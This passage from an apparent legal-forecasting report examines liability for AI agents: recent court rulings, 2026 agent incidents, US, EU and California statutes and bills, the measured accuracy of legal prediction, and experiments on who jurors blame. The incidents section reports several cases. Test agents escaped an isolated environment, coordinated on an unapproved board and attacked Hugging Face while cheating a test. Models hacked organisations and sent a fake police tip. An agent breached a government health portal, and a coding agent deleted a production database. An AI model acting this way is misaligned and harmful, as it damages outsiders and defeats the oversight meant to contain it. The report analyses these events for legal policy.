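The nine decisions also come from different legal systems and apply different laws. *Mobley* depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, *Amazon* on one word in a hacking statute, and the German orders on a remedy that doesn't require fault. None decides whether a deployer owes a stranger a duty of care, which is likely to be the main obstacle in case B.

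Most of the systems also only produced words. The cases are still relevant in one respect, because Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot misstating the refund policy, and Google for its AI accusing the publishers of fraud, though neither company had asked for or wanted that output. But people who are misled or defamed can use rules designed for statements, while the victim of a break-in has to use rules designed for conduct, which more often require intent or carelessness. The Assistant did act on a website, but it was doing what its users had asked.

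### Cases A and B

*Moffatt* gives the seller in case A some help. The manufacturer used its purchasing agent to deal with suppliers, as Air Canada used its chatbot to deal with passengers, and it can't treat the agent as a separate party when a deal turns out badly. Rivers ruled on a false statement rather than a contract, so the ruling mainly confirms what the contract cases already suggest. There is well under a 1 per cent chance that an American, English or Canadian appeal court will accept, by the end of 2030, that an AI system alone is legally responsible for what it told a customer.

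The Ninth Circuit's ruling creates more difficulty for the company in case B. If the agent runs on the user's computer, the user is probably the one who accessed the company's system. But the hacking statute requires intentional access, and the user only set a routine task. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that break-ins by AI developers' own agents during tests probably don't violate the statute, partly because no human decided to break in. The statute therefore has much the same gap as vicarious liability.

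Many AI agents run on a developer's or deployer's servers, which connect directly to other people's systems. A court could distinguish these agents from Perplexity's software on that ground and hold that the company running the agent accesses the system. There is about a 25 per cent chance that a federal appeals court will rule this way by the end of 2030, most likely in a dispute over shopping or data collection in which a website had told the company to stay away. There is about a 1 per cent chance that one will by then hold a company liable under the hacking statute for a break-in that no human intended.

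## Agent incidents without judgments and the statutes that may replace case law

In 2026 AI agents entered the computer systems of several organisations without anyone telling them to, much as the agent does in case B. None of these incidents had led to a judgment by early December, and no victim appears to have sued. Meanwhile, California has abolished one possible defence, and bills before Congress would settle questions that courts might otherwise take decades to answer.

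### What the agents did and who controlled them

The incident least like case B happened in April, when PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database and backups. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude, had deleted them within seconds during a routine task. The company that hosted the data later recovered it. PocketOS was both the main victim and the user that had chosen the agent and given it the task, so any claim against its suppliers would start with its contracts with them. The rental firms that temporarily lost their bookings were closer to strangers, but they were PocketOS's customers and probably lost only money.

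Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is a much better match for the company in case B. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes a follow-up investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. According to MIT Technology Review's *当AI失控，谁来担责？* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat in a cybersecurity test.

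Anthropic then said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Associated Press). In October, the company disclosed that its models had also sent a fake tip to the police during a test.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

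In each of the testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the same company built the model, ran the agents and set the task. A court would therefore not have to divide control among a developer, a deployer and a user, which is one of the difficulties in case B.

The lack of lawsuits probably has ordinary causes. The victims' measurable losses may be small, some victims do business with the AI companies, and a victim that learns of a breach three months late starts with poor evidence. They may also have settled privately. People whose personal data an agent exposed have less reason to keep quiet, and American lawyers regularly bring class actions over data breaches. There is about a 40 per cent chance that someone will publicly sue an AI developer over one of the 2026 break-ins by the end of 2027.

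### The intent gap in hacking law

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the statute Amazon relied on against Perplexity. Some CFAA offences cover damage the intruder caused recklessly or even accidentally, but the access itself must be intentional.

Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling in Amazon's case, software is not a person, so a court applying the statute to the Hugging Face incident would have to find a person or company that accessed the system. OpenAI is the obvious candidate because it was running the agents. The court would then ask whether OpenAI intended the access, but OpenAI had been trying to keep the agents inside a test. The agents' own attempts to get in would not count as anyone's intent. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap, because its basic offence requires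 a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made the same point to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Tucker's legal sources also expected any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden. The gap may narrow as incidents accumulate. A company that reruns a test after its agents have escaped can't say it was surprised, although knowing that something may happen is still different from intending it.

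Gabriel Weil, who wants courts to treat frontier AI like blasting, warns that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in liability that are especially serious for model developers.

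Weil's warning applies only to a careful company, because negligence doesn't require intent. Hugging Face could allege that OpenAI gave the agents too much network access, isolated the test badly or failed to watch it. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does. His analogy depends on the owner's carelessness, though the law wouldn't require carelessness to hold a tiger's owner liable.

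As in case B, a negligence claim of this kind would still have to establish a duty of care to strangers and overcome the economic loss rule, which may exclude the cost of investigating and cleaning up. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

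### The government's confidence in existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than regulation, and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has taken a similar view.

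Bessent's description fits strict liability better than the law he is defending. Suppose agents break into ten companies, and reasonable safeguards would have prevented six of the break-ins. Under negligence law, at most those six victims could recover damages. The other four could recover only under a rule that holds creators liable for what they build however careful they were, and American courts have not adopted such a rule for software.

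On 9 October a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", or face unspecified consequences. The statement gives victims no right to sue, but prompt disclosure would help them bring claims over breaches they might not otherwise hear about.

These official views don't bind judges, so they are more useful for forecasting legislation than court rulings. A president who thinks existing law is enough is less likely to sign a bill that expands it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Senator Josh Hawley, the main Republican sponsor of such bills, as at odds with the White House and much of his party.

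### The main statutes and bills

Two of the measures below are already law. The other three are proposals in Congress, and any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although its sponsors can reintroduce it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who is liable | Standard | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Creates no new liability, but limits the defences of anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the claim already requires | Whatever the claim already covers |
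| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software developers, and sometimes importers and others | Strict liability for defects | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | In committee | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Negligence, breach of warranty, and strict liability for defects | Physical, psychological, financial and reputational injury, and property damage |
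| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Announced on 1 October 2026 | Operators and developers of agents | Knowledge and recklessness for operators, lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | Damage and loss from hacking |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 | Developers | Liability despite reasonable care | Harm that agents do to third parties |

### California's ban on blaming the AI

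California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. In case B, the deployer couldn't escape liability there by arguing that the agent broke in on its own.

AB 316 changes less than it seems to. Courts have almost always rejected attempts to blame a machine, including Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot. The statute also leaves defendants free to argue that they took reasonable care, that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the victim was partly at fault. But much of the evidence that a break-in was unforeseeable is also evidence that the agent acted autonomously, which is the defence the statute bans. Suppose the deployer's expert testifies that the agent had completed a million tasks without ever trying to get past a login page. The deployer would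 present this as proof that the break-in was unforeseeable, and the claimant would argue that it was the banned defence.

Judges will therefore have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments. They will also still decide whether the deployer owed a duty of care and whether lost data counts as property damage. The statute most clearly affects the theory that an agent's decision is a superseding cause. That theory should now fail in California unless the defendant can restate it as an argument about foreseeability. There is about a 30 per cent chance that a California appeal court will rule on that distinction by the end of 2030.

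### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the developer's servers. In the chatbot cases, American courts are still debating whether software is a product. National governments have to write the directive into their own law. Products that reached the market before the cut-off date stay under the older rules, so European courts will apply both sets of rules for years.

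A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes the defect and the link easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. In assessing a product, the court must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

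The directive would help the passer-by whose leg the delivery robot broke in case C, but not the company in case B, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data that people use for professional purposes. If the agent had instead wiped someone's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of restoring them. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025, so businesses that suffer losses must rely on national tort law.

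The directive doesn't apply in England, where the Law Commission is reviewing the older product liability statute. Singapore has so far only discussed liability for agents. IMDA's paper of May 2026 worked through how existing law would apply, but it has no legal force, so Singapore's judges still have to decide who owes a duty, what care is reasonable and which losses count. The LawAI event on containment failures in August 2026 was also only a discussion of policy responses.

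### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September, would give victims a federal product liability claim. According to Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, the bill would allow claims for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect.

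Two provisions would help someone who can't reproduce an agent's behaviour in court. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a claimant could argue that a design was "manifestly unreasonable" without proposing a better one. A jury could also infer a design defect if such defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and this incident was not solely the result of other causes. An agent's break-in during a routine task might qualify, but a developer would answer that agents from every company occasionally do this, whatever their design.

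The bill demands less of deployers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent. In case B, this would shift the claim to the developer even if the deployer had made the riskiest choice, such as giving the agent unrestricted network access. Judges would have to decide whether that choice was a "substantial modification" of the system.

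The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so the economic loss rule would no longer apply to these claims. That would change the outcome of case B more than a ruling that software is a product would. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would apply to any suit begun after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. A victim of a 2026 break-in could in principle benefit from a law that Congress passes later, if the deadline for suing had not expired.

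Drug & Device Law objects that the bill's factual findings draw on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had found anyone liable. This is a fair criticism of the findings, though legislators often act before courts have settled an issue, as Congress did with section 230 for online services. The Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026, contains similar negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. Nobody had formally introduced it when Barnes & Thornburg described it.

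### Two bills aimed at agents

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote their AI Agent Accountability Act to close the intent gap. According to 葉, it would amend the CFAA to make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it. After the incidents of 2026, the developer of a leading model could hardly deny knowing this, so most disputes would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

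This would change the CFAA more than the sponsors' summary suggests. Since 2001, the statute has expressly barred civil suits under it for negligent software design. A court would have to treat that bar as repealed for agents, and a careful drafter would repeal it explicitly.

The standard for operators, who run agents but may not have built them, is harder to apply. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss, but it is unclear whose recklessness counts. If it must be the operator's, an ordinary user who set a routine task will seldom be liable. If it can be the agent's, a judge would have to decide when software is reckless, and that same question has kept courts from treating agents as employees.

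The amendment would also make financial losses easier to recover. The CFAA defines loss to include the cost of restoring data and revenue lost because service was interrupted, so the company in case B could claim the cost of rebuilding its records and its lost sales without arguing about whether data is property. It would recover nothing from a developer that had reasonable safeguards. The bill would thus replace intent with something close to negligence and still leave some victims uncompensated.

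Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act would go furthest. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. In the example of ten break-ins, the four victims whom negligence law can't help could then claim against the developer.

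Such a law would remove the main dispute in case B, over who was careless, without requiring a court to declare software abnormally dangerous. It would resemble the owner-consent statutes for cars, in which legislatures made owners liable because drivers often couldn't pay. Judges would still decide whether the agent caused the loss and whose agent it was when several companies had modified the same model. If the final text requires misconduct, they would also have to decide what counts as misconduct, since an agent can cause a loss by outbidding a competitor as well as by hacking one.

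Victims also get paid under strict liability only if the defendant has money. According to Douglas in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, insurers struggle to apply foreseeability and causation to AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to American general liability policies.

States could adopt strict liability without waiting for Congress. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, would impose it for catastrophic harm and rule out the defence that the AI acted on its own. The bill would not help a company that loses one database, because that loss would not be catastrophic. A second model bill would treat the developer of a frontier model as a manufacturer under ordinary product liability law.

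### Federal pre-emption

Congress could also take questions away from state courts by pre-empting (overriding) state law with a federal rule. Almost all the US negligence and product liability law that applies to AI agents is state law, so the wording of a pre-emption clause could matter more than any of the liability bills.

In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies.

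Earlier pre-emption cases suggest that small differences in wording decide whether victims can still sue. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman had fallen from a motorboat and been killed by its propeller. A federal statute barred states from enforcing a different "law or regulation" on boat safety equipment, but the Supreme Court held that her husband could still bring a common-law claim over the lack of a propeller guard. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the statute barred state "requirements" for medical devices that differed from federal ones. The Court held that "requirements" included common-law duties, so a patient injured by a burst catheter lost.

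The June wording looks more like the boat statute. Negligence law applies to everybody and doesn't target AI development, so claims in cases B and C would probably survive. AB 316 is at greater risk of preemption because it specifically covers AI, although California could reply that a rule on what defendants may argue in court doesn't target development. The Trump America AI Act draft would partly avoid this dispute by expressly preserving general state law.

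A federal duty of care might even help claimants. The company in case B could cite it against the objection that developers owe no duty to strangers. But a statute can impose a duty that only a regulator may enforce, and a state judge would then have to decide whether breaching it also counts as negligence.

The White House's framework for AI legislation would protect developers in other ways. The Fulcrum reports that it opposes both open-ended liability and holding developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. The second position doesn't cover the Hugging Face incident, because no third party misused anything. It might cover case B if a court classed the user's vague instructions as misuse, but giving an agent a routine task is hardly misuse.

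### How much the bills should change a forecast

Only about 2 per cent of bills introduced in recent Congresses became law. These proposals have better prospects than the average bill because the incidents attracted bipartisan attention and several overlapping drafts are circulating. Trahan has worked on both pre-emption and developer liability, and a compromise combining them is the most plausible way for either to pass.

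There is about a 15 per cent chance that, by the end of 2030, Congress will give private victims a new claim against AI developers for harm their agents cause. There is about a 50 per cent chance that it will pre-empt at least some state AI laws by then, but only about a 5 per cent chance that it will expressly bar ordinary negligence claims against developers.

None of these measures would decide case A, which depends on contract and agency law. Legislation could affect case B the most. A claim for destroyed data has perhaps a 2 per cent chance of producing a strict liability ruling under the common law, but such claims could become routine under the AI LEAD Act. A forecaster should therefore specify whether a judgment based on a new statute counts.

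## Measured accuracy of legal prediction and experiments on blame

Hardly anyone checks predictions about the law afterwards. The main exception is the US Supreme Court, whose rulings researchers have compared with forecasts for more than two decades. The Court now decides fewer than sixty argued cases in a typical year.

### Models, experts and crowds

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's predictions for the Court's 2002 term with those of 83 law professors and appellate lawyers. The model used only six facts about each case, such as its subject, the types of party and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. It predicted 75 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the experts, although the experts predicted only cases in their own fields. Stiglitz (2026) notes in *The Predictable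 Court* that taking the majority prediction of the experts on each case raises their score to 66 per cent.

The model and the experts predicted individual votes about equally well. Martin, Quinn and Ruger (2019), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, attribute the model's greater accuracy on case outcomes largely to its better predictions for the five most conservative justices, including Sandra Day O'Connor, who often had the deciding vote.

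In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) tested a more elaborate model on decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only earlier data to predict each term. The model got about 70 per cent of outcomes right.

Both results look less impressive when compared with simply guessing "reverse" every time. The Court chooses its cases and tends to take those it suspects the lower court got wrong, so the side that appeals usually wins. The court analyst Feldman puts that side's historical success rate at 66 per cent or more. In the 2024 term, always guessing "reverse" would have been right in 73 per cent of cases. Stiglitz reran both older models on that term, and neither beat this rule when limited to facts known at the time of argument.

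People who follow the Court closely have done better. FantasySCOTUS is an online contest whose players predict every justice's vote. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), the players as a group got 76 per cent of cases right in the 2024 term and 83 per cent the term before. They could listen to the oral arguments and change their predictions until shortly before the ruling.

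Stiglitz trained a language model on briefs, lower-court rulings and argument transcripts from 2010 onwards, then tested it on the 2024 term. It scored 82 per cent, but a term has so few cases that this is only about three more correct answers than the crowd and five more than the simple rule. The model was also fairly well calibrated, meaning votes it rated 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. Its probabilities for individual votes were off by about six percentage points on average.

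### What language models add

A language model can score well on old cases just by recalling them. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models the facts of 110 decided Supreme Court cases. The models matched the Court's answer 91 per cent of the time, which the researchers attribute mostly to recall. The researchers then asked the models to predict the position of an unnamed justice from a profile of that justice's legal philosophy. Accuracy averaged 83 per cent when the justice had sided with the Court but 41 per cent when the justice had dissented.

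*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which the model was less likely to remember from training. GPT-5.4 did no better than always guessing "violation" under two sets of instructions, and got one more case right than that under a third. Law students rated its reasoning highest when it followed an expert's step-by-step guide, but the guide did not improve its predictions.

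| Forecaster | What it predicted | Correct | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruger and colleagues' model, rerun | Supreme Court, 2024 term | 72% | 73% |
| Katz and colleagues' model, rerun | Supreme Court, 2024 term | 73% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | Supreme Court, 2024 term | 76% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | Supreme Court, 2024 term | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4, tested by Raina and colleagues | 22 European human rights cases | 77–82% | 77% |
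| Ten models, tested by Zheng and colleagues | Individual justices' positions in 110 cases | 62% | 50% |

Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four leading models on every argued case of the 2025 term and concluded that the usual accuracy figures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' success came from patterns in how the justices usually line up. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. Forecasters of AI cases could easily make the same mistake. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant, for example, depended on which computer had contacted Amazon's servers.

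### Questions with no precedent

These forecasters had advantages that forecasters of AI liability lack. They knew that the Court would rule, which justices would sit and which two outcomes were possible. Stiglitz had about 9,000 past votes, many by justices who were still on the Court. For case B, the break-in, a forecaster must first guess whether the victim will sue, whether the parties will settle and which state's courts will hear the claim.

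Claims like case B also have no base rate, because there are no past rulings on them to count. By contrast, "reverse" is a good guess for the Court because it has reversed so often.

A forecast is also less likely to be entirely right when a case raises several open questions. Suppose a forecaster has a 75 per cent chance of being right about each of three questions in case B: whether the deployer owed a duty, whether the harm was foreseeable and whether lost data counts as property damage. If the three are independent, the chance of getting them all right is only about 42 per cent.

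George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties tend to settle when the result is clear, so the disputes that reach judgment are close to even. Stiglitz's predictions for the Supreme Court largely fit this theory. If AI companies settle this way, the appeals that remain will also be harder to predict than the average dispute. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) gives an idea of the difficulty. On cases that had divided the judges, three older language models picked the actual winner only 46 to 54 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

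Many questions about AI agents are easier than the unusually difficult cases the Supreme Court takes. Forecasters can be fairly confident that courts won't treat software as an employee and will hold companies to the contracts their AI agents make. They should be much less confident about whether courts will treat deleted data as property.

A language model asked to play the judge can respond to different factors than human judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decision and sympathy for the defendant did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. When there is little precedent, a forecast from such a model could miss factors that influence the court's decision.

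### How English courts received an earlier expert statement

The UKJT's statement on AI follows an earlier one whose record can be checked. That statement, published in November 2019, covered cryptoassets, such as bitcoin, and smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically. According to SCL's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), its two main conclusions were that English law should treat cryptoassets as property and that a smart contract can be legally binding.

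An English court tested the first conclusion within weeks. Hackers had locked a Canadian insurance company's files and demanded about $950,000 in bitcoin. The company's insurer, an English firm, paid the ransom, traced most of the bitcoin to an exchange and asked the High Court to freeze it. To get the order, the insurer had to show that bitcoin was property. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property, things a person can physically possess and rights a person can enforce in court, and bitcoin is neither. In December 2019 Mr Justice Bryan ruled for the insurer. He found the UKJT's analysis compelling and adopted it, according to Mondaq's *Into the unknown cryptocurrency is property says English court in blackmail dispute*.

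The prediction was right but not very difficult. Mondaq's *Crypto assets as property* lists three earlier decisions, two English and one Singaporean, that reached a similar conclusion. CMS's *English High Court rules in cyber insurance case that cryptoassets are property* notes that Bryan decided an interim application without full argument from the other side.

Later law has supported the UKJT's conclusion that cryptoassets can be property. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), a High Court judge held after a full trial that the cryptocurrency Tether is property. The claimant still lost because he couldn't prove that his coins had reached the exchange he was suing. Parliament then passed the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, under which something can be property even if it fits neither traditional category. English courts have rarely had to rule on the UKJT's conclusion about smart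 contracts.

The crypto dispute most like an AI liability claim was about whether the developers of bitcoin's software owed duties to an owner who had lost access to its coins. In 2023 the Court of Appeal let the claim go to trial, but the claimant later dropped it.

The UKJT also helped make its own prediction come true. Bryan had to decide an urgent application with little opposing argument, so he had good reason to use the UKJT's detailed specialist analysis. Judges will have similar reasons to rely on the 2026 statement, so its conclusions are more likely to become law even where its reasoning is weak.

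Accepting the 2019 analysis helped the victim of a crime, but accepting the 2026 statement's rejection of vicarious liability for AI would leave some victims with nothing, so their lawyers will argue hard against it. Even so, if an English High Court judge rules by the end of 2030 on whether a company is vicariously liable for an AI system's own act, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the judge will find that it is not. The 2019 record offers less support for the UKJT's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes on its own, because that liability depends on the facts of each case, unlike the question of whether bitcoin is property.

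### Experiments on who gets the blame

In the United States, once a judge has allowed a negligence claim to proceed, a jury may have to divide the fault, as one did between Tesla and the driver of one of its cars. English judges almost always decide such claims themselves, so experiments with mock jurors are mainly useful for forecasting American verdicts.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. In the basic story, which is much like case B, a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. On average they gave the AI 78 and the user 45, a standardised difference of 0.66, usually considered medium. In a second study, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking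 gave the user 87 and the AI 47, a standardised difference of 0.96.

Another study added a developer that had either skipped its security tests or run them and ignored the results. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the loss, about equally in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions, also lowered the user's blame, from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. A user's lawyer would therefore have good reason to explain the system's separate parts.

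Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave participants a task closer to a jury's. They taught 199 Americans the basics of negligence and asked them to divide 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Each participant judged two of four stories, and about 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one.

The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. One participant had first given the victim 10 per cent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. The second time, the participant cut the deployer's share to 30 and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45. The deployer would have had 55 per cent if it had taken over the AI's share. On a $100,000 loss, the victim's larger share would reduce compensation from $90,000 to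 $75,000 in a state that deducts the victim's percentage of fault.

Among responses that had blamed the AI, 73 per cent moved some of its share to the victim or the user, but many of these participants had scaled up everyone's share in proportion. In 27 per cent of responses, the victim or user ended up with more than proportional scaling would give them. California's AB 316 stops a company from arguing that its AI acted autonomously, but jurors may still believe it did, which could benefit the company.

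Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people adjust fault to get the victim paid. Some participants learned, for example, that a victim who was half at fault would receive nothing. After participants learned about a threshold of this kind, 10 of 258 responses crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Real juries may be more strategic. A 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 per cent of the fault in states where doing so eliminates the award. Other differences between the states could explain that result.

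### Conflicting results and real trials

The two recent experiments produced different results on how much people blame the AI itself. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed it more than the user unless the user had ordered the crime, while nearly two-thirds of Nguyen and colleagues' participants gave it no blame. The methods probably explain much of this difference. Carro and Lagnado used a separate scale for each party, so participants could blame the AI without blaming the user less. Nguyen and colleagues taught their participants a legal definition of fault and required the shares they assigned to add up to 100.

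Earlier studies also conflict. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human and an automated driver both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less, but another team found that people blamed automated drivers more. A 2024 study found that people blame an AI more if they think it has a mind. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between the two, with correlations of about 0.1.

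People also assign blame differently from how they assign payment. In a study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, people held both users and developers responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more.

Participants in these experiments read a short story in which the facts are certain, whereas jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses dispute the facts, perhaps for weeks, and then have to persuade one another. A judge will also have decided whether the defendant owed a duty at all. Neither experiment asked participants to divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer. In Nguyen and colleagues' story about lost data, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups, so the result probably overstates how much a jury would blame the company in case B.

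The results still help predict which parties will bear most of the fault. If an American jury divides fault for a break-in that no human ordered, there is about an 80 per cent chance that it will assign more than half of it to the developer and deployer combined. A forecast of their exact shares would be little better than a guess.

### Public forecasts

Predictions by people in the field offer limited help. The Laboratory of Law and Artificial Intelligence's *Legal AI Predictions 2025 for the U.S* scored 141 predictions by 68 leaders in legal AI and rated 78 correct, 42 partly correct and 21 wrong. The predictions averaged only 3.1 out of 5 for specificity. Those about courts had the second-lowest overall score of the ten categories, and only copyright scored lower.

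Forecasting websites require more precise questions, but questions about liability for AI agents are hard to find. Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025) is loosely related. It was about whether a court would order a company to pay at least $100 million before 2026 for its use of data to train a large AI model. On 30 October 2025, 104 forecasters put the chance at 15.5 per cent. The question covered two months and did not concern harm by agents. In Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, people competed against language models, but the questions were about Supreme Court cases.

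A better question for such a site would be whether anyone will publicly sue an AI developer by the end of 2027 over one of the 2026 break-ins. Forecasters would learn the answer in about a year, but may have to wait until 2030 or later for an appeal court to rule.
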